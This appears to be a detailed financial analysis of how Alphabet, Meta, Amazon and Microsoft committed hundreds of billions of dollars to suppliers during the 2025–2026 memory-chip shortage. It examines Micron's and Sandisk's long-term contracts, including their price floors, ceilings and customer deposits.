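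More than 40% of the unconditional obligations fall due after 2030, as one would expect if many are long energy contracts. The equipment payments peak in 2027 and almost end after 2030. Between those dates they are a fairly steady $25–29 billion a year, which looks more like a few multi-year supply contracts than separate orders. If so, Amazon has also reserved production years ahead, though on a much smaller scale than Alphabet.

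The August tally's figure of about $130 billion for June could be the sum of both amounts or the equipment alone. Bloomberg's July count of nearly $2.4 trillion allows a rough check. Subtracting Alphabet's $902 billion, Meta's almost $700 billion, and Microsoft's purchases and leases leaves at most $240–275 billion for all of Amazon's commitments, including leases. Amazon's leases that had not begun were worth $96.4 billion in December 2025 and $164.9 billion in September 2026. If the leases' value in June was between those two amounts, Amazon's purchases were at most about $180 billion.

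That is compatible with $130 billion for energy, content, software and equipment together. If the $130 billion had been for equipment alone, total purchases would have been well over $200 billion. This assumes that Bloomberg counted both kinds of purchase, but leaving servers out of a count of AI spending would be odd. Amazon's commitments therefore probably almost doubled in the third quarter, from about $130 billion to $254.4 billion, a much faster rise than Alphabet's or Meta's.

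Amazon still looks far more cautious than the other two, partly because of how it defines a commitment. In February it said it expected about $200 billion of capex in 2026, and The Next Web later put the budget at $220 billion. A $220 billion budget averages $55 billion a quarter, but only $14.0 billion is due under Amazon's equipment agreements in the last quarter of 2026. Some of the remaining $41 billion will pay for equipment that suppliers have already delivered, and some for building work and smaller purchases. Much of the rest is presumably for open orders, which Amazon leaves out of its total because it could cancel them, whereas Alphabet includes open purchase orders in its total.

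As a rough upper estimate, cancellable orders could add about $158 billion to Amazon's total. Amazon's equipment agreements require payments of about $62 billion over the coming year, and the estimate assumes that cancellable orders make up all the rest of a $220 billion annual budget. Amazon's total would then be a little over $410 billion, close to Meta's but less than half of Alphabet's. Amazon is more heavily committed than its published figures suggest, but the definition does not account for most of the gap with Alphabet.

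An order that Amazon can cancel next month exposes it to less risk than a fixed contract through 2030, even if it intends to take delivery of both. The size of the difference depends on the terms, since a supplier may charge a fee for cancelling or give Amazon lower priority next time.

### The totals beside 2026 capex

Measured against a year's capex, Alphabet's commitments look by far the heaviest. Over the next year alone, Alphabet and Meta are much closer.

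| $ billion | Alphabet | Meta | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments at June 30, 2026 | 811.0 | 349.3 | About 130 |
| Commitments at September 30, 2026 | 924.4 | 454.5 | 254.4 |
| Capex expected in 2026 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 220 |
| September commitments in years of 2026 capex | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Due over the next year | 213 | About 134 | About 62 (equipment only) |

Alphabet reports what it owes over the next twelve months. Meta and Amazon give amounts for the last quarter of 2026 and all of 2027, so the table scales those fifteen-month amounts to twelve months. The ratios use the midpoint of each guidance range. Meta's range, which it narrowed in October from $130–145 billion, includes principal payments on finance leases, leases that work much like buying an asset on credit.

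Alphabet and Meta have each promised to pay roughly as much over the next year as they expect to spend on capex in 2026. Alphabet's higher ratio therefore comes almost entirely from later years, with more than three-quarters of its commitments due after September 2027. Part of the commitments will never become capex, so the two companies have not necessarily committed all their capex for the coming year.

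Relative to revenue, Meta has promised suppliers about as much as Alphabet has, even before counting its much larger leases. Alphabet's revenue in the third quarter was $127.6 billion and Meta's was $64.6 billion, so each company's promises to suppliers equaled about seven quarters of its current revenue.

Amazon's ratio is the least informative of the three. Its capital spending covers robots and satellites as well as data centers, and its commitments leave out cancellable orders but include films, software and decades of electricity.

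All these ratios use 2026 capex, although most of the payments are due later. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, said in October that the company's capex would increase significantly in 2027, CNA reported. If it reached $300 billion a year, for example, Alphabet's $924.4 billion in commitments would equal about three years of capex instead of more than four and a half.

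## Why buyers commit years ahead

In the spring of 2025, memory buyers could still negotiate lower prices. Nvidia opened talks in May with the three main DRAM makers about its 2026 supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the early prices were well below those of 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*, which draws on the Taipei market research firm TrendForce. In the third quarter, companies installed more AI servers than the market had expected, and the big cloud companies stockpiled DDR5, the current generation of ordinary DRAM. A widespread shortage followed. Within a year DRAM prices had risen about fivefold, which gave every large buyer a reason to reserve supply early.

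### How the shortage arose

An AI server needs HBM as well as roughly eight to ten times as much DRAM as a traditional server, according to *Wall Street thinks memory is AI's golden ticket* (Roytburg, 2026). Language models move large amounts of data for relatively little calculation, so memory often limits their speed. Without HBM, accelerators would often sit idle waiting for data. *Total Recall*, a report for the investment bank William Blair (Naji and Bilbao, 2026), estimates that over the past two decades, processor speed has grown threefold every two years, while the rate at which DRAM delivers data has grown only 1.6-fold every two years.

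HBM also uses much more factory capacity than ordinary DRAM. The silicon wafers that yield one gigabyte of HBM could yield about three gigabytes of DDR5. Micron gave this ratio in its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) and warned that it rises with each generation of HBM. Google's Ironwood TPU carries 192 gigabytes of HBM, and Anthropic has committed to use up to a million of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion* (2026). A million of these chips would need 192 million gigabytes of HBM, and the same wafers could have made about 576 million gigabytes of DDR5, enough for 36 million laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

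Memory makers moved production to HBM because it was more profitable. In January 2026, Naji and Bilbao estimated HBM's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, at 55–65%, compared with a historical 25–45% for DRAM. SK hynix was using more than half of its DRAM wafers for HBM. With fewer wafers left for ordinary DRAM, the price of server DDR5 rose until its profitability began to catch up with HBM's. Makers then favored both kinds of server memory over memory for phones and personal computers.

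Estimates of how much memory now goes to servers vary widely. Roytburg cites analysts at the investment bank Jefferies who put servers at 60–70% of memory demand, up from about 30% before the AI boom. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects HBM and server modules to take 51% of DRAM output in 2026, measured in bits. In *Forecast*, a summary from the research firm Gartner, Pant (2026) puts servers at only 38% of bits and 45% of revenue. The analysts probably count different products, but even the lowest figure is above the 30% or so that Jefferies gives for the years before the boom.

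Memory makers could not build new factories quickly enough to respond. They had invested cautiously after heavy losses in 2022 and 2023, when they sold memory for less than it cost to make (Aasholm, *The Memory Market Isn't Correcting*, 2025). In December 2025, Micron expected its first new factory in Idaho to produce wafers in mid-2027, a second to operate by the end of 2028, and one in New York to add supply from 2030. The clean rooms that house the equipment were also taking longer to build. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) forecasts that new factories across the industry will not add substantial output until 2028.

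Until then, most of the growth in supply has to come from existing factories. Makers can fit more memory on each wafer by adopting newer production methods, but this helps less than it used to. Patel, Wang and Xie (2026) calculate in *Memory Mania* that DRAM density only doubled over the past decade, whereas at its fastest it rose roughly a hundredfold per decade. Micron expected the industry to ship about 20% more DRAM in 2026.

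The DRAM shortfall is small. TrendForce puts it at 1–2% of demand in 2026, and Gartner puts it at 6.3%. TrendForce's figure may be lower because high prices had already led some phone and computer makers to buy less. Gartner expects a 6.3% shortfall to raise prices by 125%, or about 20% for each percentage point of missing supply. Prices rise this much because few buyers can do without memory. A company that has already paid for accelerators will pay almost any price for the memory that makes them usable.

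### Prices and deliveries

By late October 2025, some hyperscalers had agreed to pay up to 50% more for DRAM in the fourth quarter, but they were receiving only about 70% of the server memory they ordered. Smaller customers received 35–40% of their orders, according to Knight's (2025) *DRAM prices soar as hyperscalers pay 50% more for only partial orders*, which draws on DigiTimes and Tom's Hardware.

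Most large buyers pay contract prices, which they negotiate with the makers, usually each quarter. The table gives TrendForce's figures for conventional DRAM, which excludes HBM.

| Quarter | Change in contract price from the quarter before | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | Up 45–50% | Reported |
| Q1 2026 | Up about 95% | Reported |
| Q2 2026 | Up 58–63% | Forecast |
| Q3 2026 | Up 13–18% | Forecast |
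| Q4 2026 | Up 10–15% | Forecast |
| Q1 2027 | Up 5–10% | Forecast |
| Q2 2027 | Up 3–8% | Forecast |
| Q3 2027 | Up 0–5% | Forecast |
| Q4 2027 | Up 0–5% | Forecast |

Evertiq (2026) reported the first figure, and Tom's Hardware reported the next two. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) gives the forecast for the third quarter of 2026, and EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives the later ones.

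Prices in the third quarter of 2026 were about 5.3 times their level a year earlier, based on the midpoint of each range. Similarly, the contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose to about 5.5 times its starting level between October 2025 and September 2026, according to TrendForce data in Observer.

Some published price increases are much larger. IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* reports rises of about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third. But the DRAM industry's revenue grew only 24.5% in the third quarter, to more than $192.6 billion, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. If average prices had risen 40%, makers would have shipped about 11% less memory, even though they were trying to maximize output. So the lower figures are more believable for the whole market, though the prices of some products may well have risen 40%.

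DRAM is still scarce, but its price growth has slowed because price ceilings in long-term contracts cover nearly half of the volume customers buy, and phone and computer makers are close to the most they can afford. HBM prices are following a different schedule. Evertiq shows no price change for HBM4, the newest generation, from the second quarter of 2026 to the fourth, but TrendForce expects HBM contract prices to rise 70–140% in 2027. Much of the increase in accelerator memory costs is therefore still to come.

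### The effect on budgets

Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its $190 billion capex budget, or about 13%, to higher prices for memory chips and other components, Tom's Hardware reported. Meta also cited component prices, "particularly memory", when it raised the top of its 2026 capex range from $135 billion to $145 billion.

TrendForce estimates that memory will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2026 estimate is far above the 15–30% that Deloitte's figures suggest, though Deloitte's figures may reflect earlier prices. The 2027 estimate is hard to believe. TrendForce expects total capex to grow by 50% that year, so if memory took 68%, spending on everything else would have to fall by about 9%. Yet the firm also expects server shipments to grow faster in 2027 than the 17% it gives for 2026. More servers would need more processors, buildings and power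 equipment, so either memory's share will be lower or total capex will be higher than TrendForce estimates.

### Foundries and packaging

Hyperscalers have to reserve more than memory. An accelerator starts as a wafer at a foundry, usually TSMC. Advanced packaging then mounts the finished chip and its HBM side by side so that data can pass between them quickly. TSMC's version, CoWoS, has also been scarce. Nvidia booked an estimated 800,000 to 850,000 wafers of CoWoS capacity for 2026, more than half of the total, according to Tom's Hardware. AMD, Broadcom and Google's TPU program had to compete for the rest. TSMC does not expect its US packaging plants to reach volume production until 2028.

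These bottlenecks also affect one another. SK hynix, for example, relies on TSMC to make the bottom layer of its HBM4, so HBM production now needs some foundry capacity too.

Nvidia reserves the wafers, packaging and HBM for the accelerators it sells. Hyperscalers that design their own chips must secure all three themselves or through a partner such as Broadcom, and the quantities have to match. A company with wafers for 100,000 chips, packaging for 80,000 and HBM for 60,000 can finish only 60,000 chips.

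Delays in cheaper parts can also hold up a whole data center. Tom's Hardware reported waits of about 128 weeks for large power transformers, 35 to 40 weeks for some power-management and control chips, and up to six months for server processors.

### The buyer's calculation

Reserving memory can make sense even for a company that isn't sure it will need it. As an invented example, suppose a hyperscaler has ordered $75 million of accelerators and other equipment for next year and needs $25 million of memory to run them. The working servers would earn $30 million a year after running costs, but only if customers want the computing.

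If the company reserves the memory and then doesn't need it, it must still buy the memory and might resell it at a 40% loss, or $10 million. If it waits, then needs the memory and can't get any for a year, it loses that year's $30 million. When the chance of needing the memory is 25%, the expected loss is $7.5 million either way. Above 25%, reserving costs less on average.

In practice, a large buyer that waits will probably get part of its order. The table shows how the calculation changes if the company receives 70% of the memory it ordered, as hyperscalers did in late 2025, leaving 30% of its servers idle.

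| Invented figures, $ million | Loss from reserving memory it does not need | Loss from waiting when it does need it | Reserving pays if the chance of need is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory without a reservation | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 70% arrives, at the old price | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| 70% arrives, at a price 50% higher | 10 | 17.8 | 36% |
| The same, but surplus memory loses 60% of its value | 15 | 17.8 | 46% |

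The last row matters most for the hyperscalers. A company is most likely to have surplus memory when demand for AI is weak, and its competitors would then be trying to sell theirs too. A resale loss that looks modest for one company could be severe if all of them have reserved too much. But if memory prices are still rising, a company could resell its surplus at a profit.

Companies can also avoid leaving accelerators idle by using less memory in each one. IT之家 reported in October 2026 that Nvidia was considering eight layers of HBM instead of twelve in its planned Rubin Ultra. Each accelerator would have a third less HBM, so the same supply of DRAM chips could equip up to 50% more accelerators. That would reduce the loss from waiting in the example, but the accelerators would be less capable.

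### How reservations deepen the shortage

Buyers who reserve supply protect themselves by shifting the shortage to other buyers. Suppose memory makers produce 100 units, customers want 106, and some customers have already reserved 75. The others want 31 units but only 25 remain, so about a fifth of their orders go unfilled. Without reservations, everyone could have received about 94% of what they wanted.

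In October 2026, Asianet Newsable's *Micron CEO Says ‘We Cannot Fulfill The Demand’* reported that customers had already committed to more than 75% of Micron's 2027 output. In *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026), Gerry Chen of Team Group, which buys memory chips and assembles them into modules, warned that the imbalance between supply and demand would worsen as memory makers signed more long-term agreements.

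When some buyers reserve supply in advance, others have more reason to do the same. TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* reported in January 2026 that American cloud companies were locking in capacity and forcing other buyers to accept higher prices. 聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%* reported that by the fourth quarter, PC makers were still buying actively despite weak sales prospects because they expected DRAM to remain scarce in 2027.

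Reservations may ease the shortage later. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said long agreements gave the company the confidence to plan investments in manufacturing. But a factory that Micron approves today won't be ready in time to supply memory next year.

### Whether buyers are ordering too much

Shortages encourage customers to order more than they need. A buyer who expects to receive 70% of an order can ask for 143 units to get 100. Patel and colleagues write that companies placed double and triple orders across the supply chain during the pandemic, and that memory makers struggled to tell real demand from panic buying.

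Some of the recent demand has also gone into stockpiles, including some of the DDR5 that hyperscalers bought in 2025. But there is little sign that they were still hoarding by the end of that year. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) described their stocks as steady, while module makers and companies that build servers for businesses were running short. Steady stocks suggest that the hyperscalers were using memory about as fast as they received it.

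A better test of whether buyers were padding their orders came in late 2026, when Chinese cloud companies reduced their orders for 2027. According to 聯合新聞網's *中系 CSP 需求下修壓抑價格展望 2027年記憶體產值增速放緩*, North American cloud companies immediately took the DRAM that some of the Chinese companies gave up. If the earlier orders had been mostly padding, DRAM makers would have had trouble finding other buyers so quickly, although the North American companies may themselves have been stockpiling.

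The two groups' combined orders for solid-state drives fell, however, because the Chinese companies could not get enough GPUs and cut their orders by more than the North American companies increased theirs. The Chinese companies had apparently planned to buy storage for servers they would be unable to complete. Buyers can over-order in this way without panic or deception, because each order is reasonable on its own, but a shortage of one part leaves them with too much of another.

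The DRAM cuts also affected only purchases outside long-term agreements. Under a long contract, a buyer that has to pay for what it reserves has less reason to inflate its orders, but it also has less freedom to reduce them when its plans change, which makes honest mistakes more expensive.

### A lasting change or another cycle

Memory makers and some analysts believe the market has changed for good, or at least for many years. Aasholm argued in November 2025 that other customers used to postpone purchases when prices rose, but AI companies do not, and that makers had learned to prefer high margins to high volumes. He cited Micron, whose margin on products unrelated to AI had risen by about 18% while shipments stayed flat, and the smaller Taiwanese maker Nanya, whose revenue had grown about 80% in a quarter with no increase in volume.

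These figures show that customers were willing to pay much more for the same amount of memory. But that happens in any boom when factories are full, so we can't tell from them whether this one will last. Makers also haven't stayed as cautious as Aasholm described. Micron raised its investment budget a month later and brought forward its first Idaho factory, and the other major makers have expansion plans too. Evertiq's *Growth surge masks structural strain in semiconductor market* reports that by April 2026, Aasholm himself said the market was in a "balloon phase" and that companies were building data centers for demand that had not yet appeared.

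In July 2026, SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, predicted that 2027 would be the industry's worst year ever for supply and that demand would exceed the company's capacity beyond 2030, Observer reported. Mehrotra expects supply to remain tight through 2028. Both men know their order books better than outsiders, but they also benefit when customers fear a long shortage and sign long contracts.

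Willy Shih, a Harvard Business School professor who has followed the chip industry since the 1980s, sees the present boom as a bigger version of earlier ones and expects it to end the same way. He told Roytburg that for 60 years companies have rushed to add capacity when prices were high, the new factories have opened at about the same time, and prices have crashed.

Patel and colleagues found that earlier memory booms tended to peak and reverse within one or two years. In the mid-1990s, demand from Windows computers pushed leading memory makers' gross margins well above 50%, and companies announced about 50 new factories in 1995 and 1996. Prices then fell by more than 60%. Surpluses persist because makers rarely stop production in a slump. They have already paid for the factory and can still earn cash on each chip.

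Even so, Patel and colleagues expect this boom to be bigger and longer than earlier ones. Their point about density is probably the best argument that this one is different. Makers now depend more on new factories to increase supply, and those take years to build. The industry has also shrunk from about 20 significant DRAM makers in the mid-1990s to three or four, which makes it easier for each to hold back. But if all the makers built too much, slow construction would only delay a surplus.

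The NAND market already looks like an ordinary cycle. Makers are expanding production, phone and computer companies are buying less, and TrendForce now expects oversupply and lower prices in 2027. DRAM has not reached that point. TrendForce expects DRAM prices to stop rising in the second half of 2027, at about seven times their level in late summer 2025, based on the midpoints of its ranges. Even a 60% fall from there would leave DRAM almost three times as expensive as it was before the shortage.

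For DRAM, the two sides disagree mainly about what happens from 2028, when the new factories should be producing in volume. Both expect memory to be scarce until then, so buyers have good reason to reserve it. They have less reason to reserve it for 2029 to 2031, yet Alphabet's supply agreements run through 2032, and Micron has customers signed up into 2031. Contracts that long make sense if Kwak is right about demand beyond 2030, but if Shih is right, buyers will still be taking memory under contract after the shortage has ended.

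## How long-term memory contracts work

Contracts of this length are new to the memory business. In *Revenue and Customer Contract Liabilities*, a note in its annual report for the year to August 2025, Micron described nearly all its customer contracts as short-term, with fixed, negotiated prices and payment due soon after delivery. Because customers and makers agreed on prices each quarter, customers could order less and wait when prices fell, and makers could charge more or sell to someone else when prices rose.

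That arrangement gives a memory maker little assurance that anyone will want the output of a factory that takes years to build. The Stack describes Micron's long-term contracts as insurance for its spending on new factories. Micron announced its first five-year agreement on its earnings call for the quarter ending in February 2026, and by late June it had signed 16. The future revenue guaranteed by these agreements rose from just over $5 billion on May 28 to about $100 billion by June 24.

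### Volume and length

Micron has 16 long-term contracts, which it calls Strategic Customer Agreements, and it described their terms on its June earnings call (*MU Q3 2026 Earnings*). Four are with "very large" customers, three with medium-sized ones, and the rest with smaller companies in the car industry. Most run for five years, from the start of 2026 to the end of 2030, while the car companies' agreements generally last three. Together they cover about 20% of Micron's DRAM volume and a third of its NAND volume over the period.

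Lichtenberg says the four very large customers are hyperscalers in *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* (2026). That is plausible, but Micron did not say so on the call, and Nvidia and Apple also buy very large amounts of memory.

Each agreement commits the customer to buying a set volume each year. On a separate call with analysts, Micron's chief business officer, Sumit Sadana, said that customers had wanted more than the company was willing to promise. They therefore still have to buy some of their memory elsewhere or at the market price, but they are less likely to end up with a surplus because they have reserved less than they expect to use.

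The contracts are take-or-pay for each year's volume, and no clause allows the customer to cancel.

### The floor and the ceiling

The two sides still negotiate the price every quarter, but in the largest agreements the price must stay between a floor and a ceiling. The ceiling for existing products is generally the market price in the second quarter of 2026. A few agreements, which account for a modest part of the revenue, have fixed prices or no price limits.

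Micron has not published the floor price, but it said that selling at the floor would earn it a gross margin well above that of its best quarter in any earlier boom. Lichtenberg puts that earlier peak in the low 60% range. Micron's gross margin in the quarter to May 2026 was 84.9%, so memory that sold for $100 cost about $15 to make. At the same cost, a 62% margin requires a price of about $40. The floor is therefore probably at least 40% of the ceiling, and higher if Micron allowed for the cost increases it expects.

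The contracted revenue suggests an upper limit on the floor price. At the prices and output of the quarter to May, 20% of Micron's DRAM and a third of its NAND would bring in about $170 billion by the end of 2030. The $100 billion that Micron reported assumes the floor price, which would then be about 60% of the ceiling. If Micron's output grows, the same $100 billion covers more memory, so the floor must be lower. A floor between 40% and 60% of the ceiling fits both calculations.

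According to TrendForce's figures, DRAM contract prices in the second quarter of 2026 were about 4.6 times their level in the third quarter of 2025, so even the floor price is roughly two to three times what buyers paid before the shortage. Brian Chin, an analyst at the investment bank Stifel, told clients that the historical ceiling for Micron's profitability had become its floor. The same is probably true of recent prices.

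The price ceiling applies to existing products, which limits how much it protects buyers. Micron can charge a premium for new products, such as DDR6 or a new generation of HBM, and the two sides will negotiate that premium later. A hyperscaler that builds its servers around DDR6 in 2029 will get little benefit from a ceiling on DDR5. The value of a five-year ceiling therefore depends heavily on how the contracts limit the premiums, which Micron has not explained in detail.

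Micron also accepts limits on what it can charge. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley wrote that the disclosures had led some investors to think the company was capping its prices. Once it has signed all the agreements it plans, Micron expects about 40% of its revenue to come from contracts with fixed prices or with ceilings at or near second-quarter 2026 levels. In return, it gets guaranteed sales, and customers in less profitable industries can plan around a known maximum price. Ceilings may also help Micron keep its customers, since Vivek Arya of Bank of America warned that very high memory prices could act as a "tax" on data-center spending and drive away buyers of phones and cars.

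### Deposits and default

Customers also have to provide security, which totals $22 billion across the 16 agreements. About $18 billion of this is cash that they deposit with Micron. The remaining $4 billion or so is mostly letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if the customer does not.

A Micron customer's deposit is separate from what it pays for memory. The customer pays the full price and gets the deposit back over time, mostly in the second half of the contract. In the invented server order at the beginning, by contrast, the buyer's $10 million deposit reduced what it still owed. Micron can use the money as it likes until it returns it, S&P Global (2026) reports. The deposit resembles a loan from the customer, and Micron records the cash as financing and excludes it from its free cash flow.

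Sadana described the deposits as a contingency and a show of good faith. This fits Micron's finances better than the Korea Times's account, which presents the $22 billion as customers funding new capacity. Micron already had $30.2 billion of cash and investments at the end of May and planned to return all its excess cash to shareholders over time. The deposits are still large enough to help fund new capacity, since they equal about two-thirds of the $27 billion that Micron expected to invest in the year to August 2026.

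If a customer fails to buy what it promised, Micron can keep part of the deposit. Sadana was clear that this is one remedy among several and that the customer still owes Micron for the rest of the volume. Lichtenberg writes that customers who walk away do not get their money back, which could wrongly suggest that they owe nothing more. It is unclear whether Micron would enforce its claim to the rest against one of its largest customers in a slump.

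Much less is known about what a customer can do if Micron fails to deliver. In general, US commercial law lets a buyer purchase replacement goods and claim the extra cost from the supplier, but contracts can limit such claims. In a severe shortage, the buyer might find no replacement memory at any price and have to leave expensive accelerators idle. That would be a bigger loss than the extra cost of memory, and supply contracts often exclude that kind of loss. The buyer would also want its deposit back. The deposit looks safe while Micron has far more cash than debt, but the memory industry's finances have changed quickly before.

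### Security and contracted revenue

The $100 billion is what customers must pay for memory, and it is the figure that corresponds to a purchase commitment in their accounts. The $22 billion is security that customers provide and should eventually get back. News reports often give both figures as the amount that customers have committed, but adding the two would be a mistake.

The $100 billion is also a minimum. It is the smallest volume each customer must buy multiplied by the lowest price that customer can pay, added up across the 14 agreements with a defined price. In accounting terms, it is part of Micron's backlog.

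Rooprai reported for Reuters that by September 30 the security had risen to $32 billion and the contracted revenue to about $150 billion. 鲍 adds in *美光电话会* that Micron then had 26 agreements, including extensions, and that some ran into 2031 because customers wanted supply after 2030. Most of Micron's negotiations at the time concerned 2028.

Actual revenue should be much higher than the minimum. According to 鲍, Micron's management expects the agreements to bring in more than 35% of the company's revenue through 2030. Micron forecast $61.5 billion of revenue for the quarter to early December 2026. If it earned that much every quarter until the end of 2030, 35% would be about $365 billion, nearly two and a half times the contracted minimum. That gap is consistent with a price floor of a little over 40% of recent prices.

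### Sandisk, Samsung and SK hynix

Sandisk, which makes NAND but not DRAM, has signed similar contracts. In April 2026 it had five, and three of them guaranteed at least $42 billion of revenue, according to MarketBeat's *Sandisk Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. MarketBeat's *Sandisk Q4 Earnings Call Highlights* reported that by August, Sandisk had signed five more, including two expansions of earlier ones, and its eight customers had committed to at least $93.9 billion at floor prices.

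| | Micron, June 2026 | Micron, September 2026 | Sandisk, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 16 | 26, including extensions | 10, including expansions |
| Minimum revenue, $ billion | About 100 | About 150 | 93.9 |
| Deposits and guarantees, $ billion | 22 | 32 | 16.5 |
| Security as a share of minimum revenue | 22% | 21% | 18% |
| Longest agreement | To 2030 for most customers | To 2031 | Five years |

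Sandisk's contracts differ in a few details. They set quarterly volumes that increase over the life of the agreement. Part of the price is fixed, and the rest varies between a floor and a ceiling. Sandisk also relied less on cash, at least initially. Its guarantees exceeded $11 billion in April, but its balance sheet for the quarter that had just ended included only $0.4 billion of prepayments. Financial institutions manage some of the guarantees.

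赵 reports in *闪迪电话会* that Sandisk signed no further agreements between August and late October. It had committed about half its supply for the fiscal year ending in mid-2027 and about two-thirds for the year after. Existing customers were discussing extensions, and chief executive David Goeckeler said they had underestimated how much NAND they would need. That is a little surprising, given TrendForce's forecast of a NAND surplus in 2027. These customers may want more storage even as the overall market has too much, but Sandisk also has an incentive to emphasize demand on an earnings call.

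Samsung, the largest memory maker, has reportedly set aside up to 70% of its capacity for customers with long-term contracts. That share is much larger than the 20% of DRAM covered by Micron's June agreements, but it doesn't show how long Samsung's contracts last, what prices they set or how firmly they bind the buyer. A maker can set aside capacity for a customer whose contract has no take-or-pay clause.

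SK hynix is signing long-term contracts too. Nearly half of all DRAM is under price ceilings, which gives some idea of how widespread these contracts are. Micron earns only about a fifth of the industry's DRAM revenue, so even if all its output had a ceiling, more than a third of the other makers' output would need one as well. Most of that must come from Samsung and SK hynix. Since Micron has ceilings on only part of its output, the share of Samsung's and SK hynix's output with ceilings is probably closer to half.

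### What each side gains or loses

In a hypothetical contract, a buyer agrees to take one million memory modules a year for five years. The market price at signing, $100 a module, becomes the ceiling. The floor is $50, and each module costs $15 to make. The buyer must pay at least $250 million over five years and deposits a fifth of that, $50 million.

| Market price in a given year | Contract price | Buyer pays, $ million | Same modules at the market price, $ million | Buyer's gain or loss, $ million | Supplier's gross profit, $ million |
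|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $100 | 100 | 200 | +100 | 85 |
| $100 | $100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 85 |
| $70 | $70 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 55 |
| $30 | $50 | 50 | 30 | −20 | 35 |

If the market price doubles, the buyer saves $100 million in a year. The supplier earns $85 million but could have earned $185 million by selling the modules to someone else. If the price falls to $30, the buyer pays $20 million more than the market price, and the supplier earns $35 million instead of $15 million. Between the floor and the ceiling, the contract guarantees the buyer's supply and the supplier's sales without changing the price.

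The supplier gains more than this in a slump if the buyer also needs fewer modules. Suppose the market price is $30 and the buyer can use only half a million modules. Without a contract, it would spend $15 million. With the contract, it pays $50 million. If it can resell the surplus at the market price, it gets $15 million back and is $20 million worse off than without the contract. If nobody wants the surplus, it is $35 million worse off.

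The buyer's potential saving in a boom looks much larger than its potential loss in a slump, but the slump could last longer. If the market price is $150 for two years and $30 for the next three, the buyer ends up $40 million ahead. If the price is $150 for one year and $30 for the next four, the buyer is $30 million behind. The deposit adds a small cost in either case. If it earns no interest and the buyer could have made 4% elsewhere, the full $50 million deposit costs the buyer $2 million a year.

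A price of $30 would not be extraordinarily low. If the example's $100 represents the DRAM price in the second quarter of 2026, the price would have been well below $30 a year earlier and about $22 in the third quarter of 2025, just before the shortage. TrendForce's forecasts imply a market price of about $155 by the end of 2027. If they are right, a buyer with a ceiling set in the second quarter of 2026 would then pay about a third less than the market price.

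For a hyperscaler, the guaranteed supply may be worth more than the price ceiling, since missing memory can leave a whole server idle. This helps explain why buyers accepted price floors far above what they had paid a year before.

### Traces in the buyers' accounts

If hyperscalers have signed these contracts, the security they provided should appear in their financial reports. A cash deposit goes to the supplier and becomes an asset on the buyer's balance sheet. If the buyer instead keeps the money but agrees not to spend it, it becomes restricted cash. A letter of credit may appear only in the notes.

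Meta reported in *Commitments and Contingencies* that $5.00 billion of its money market funds were restricted at the end of March 2026 because of a multi-year purchase agreement. It expected to regain use of the money once it had made the purchases. By the end of June, the restricted amount had risen to almost $11 billion.

Meta did not mention memory, so linking the $11 billion to memory contracts is an inference. The terms resemble those of a memory contract, and the dates fit. Sandisk signed its first three agreements in the quarter that ended around the time of Meta's March report, and most of the guarantees it had obtained by late April were not cash on its balance sheet. But a supplier of accelerators, network equipment or cloud capacity could have asked for similar security. If the $11 billion is for memory contracts, and Meta provided security at about the same rate as Micron's and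 Sandisk's customers, it would correspond to $50–60 billion of purchases.

Microsoft's accounts contain a larger but less convincing sign of deposits for memory. "Other investing" increased by $22.2 billion, mainly for buying components, a description that could cover such deposits. Micron expected $18 billion of cash from all 16 of its agreements, so it could not have received all of the increase.

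Microsoft's purchase commitments also make large memory deposits less likely. At the rates that Micron and Sandisk obtained, $22.2 billion of security would accompany more than $100 billion of purchases over about five years, and most of the payments would fall after June 2027. But Microsoft had only $25.1 billion of purchase commitments due after that date. Even if all of that was for memory, contracts with payments spread evenly through 2030 could total only about $32 billion.

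Microsoft may have paid unusually large deposits or signed shorter contracts. It may also have advanced money to its server manufacturers to buy parts, probably including some memory. Any of these would fit the wording.

The timing of the supply agreements in Alphabet's accounts suggests that it has been buying memory under contracts like these. Its long-term supply agreements jumped in the second quarter of 2026, when Micron signed most of its contracts, and Alphabet expected most of its agreements to end in 2030, as Micron's do. By September, Alphabet's agreements extended to 2032 and some of Micron's to 2031. But even if Alphabet had signed every contract that Micron and Sandisk reported around the end of June, those contracts would account for at most about a third of that second-quarter increase.

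### How much of the $1.97 trillion could be memory

The four companies have not disclosed a figure for memory, and Alphabet declined to comment, so any estimate has to rely on suppliers' disclosures, buyers' spending on memory, or the limits implied by the buyers' accounts. The fair comparison for that estimate is the corrected total of $1.52 trillion.

The suppliers' figures are the closest to direct evidence. Around the end of June, Micron had about $100 billion of contracted revenue and Sandisk had $59.8 billion. Together that is about $160 billion, slightly more than a tenth of the corrected tally. The $160 billion includes sales to car companies and other customers outside the tally, but it excludes Samsung and SK hynix, whose contracts are probably worth more than Micron's.

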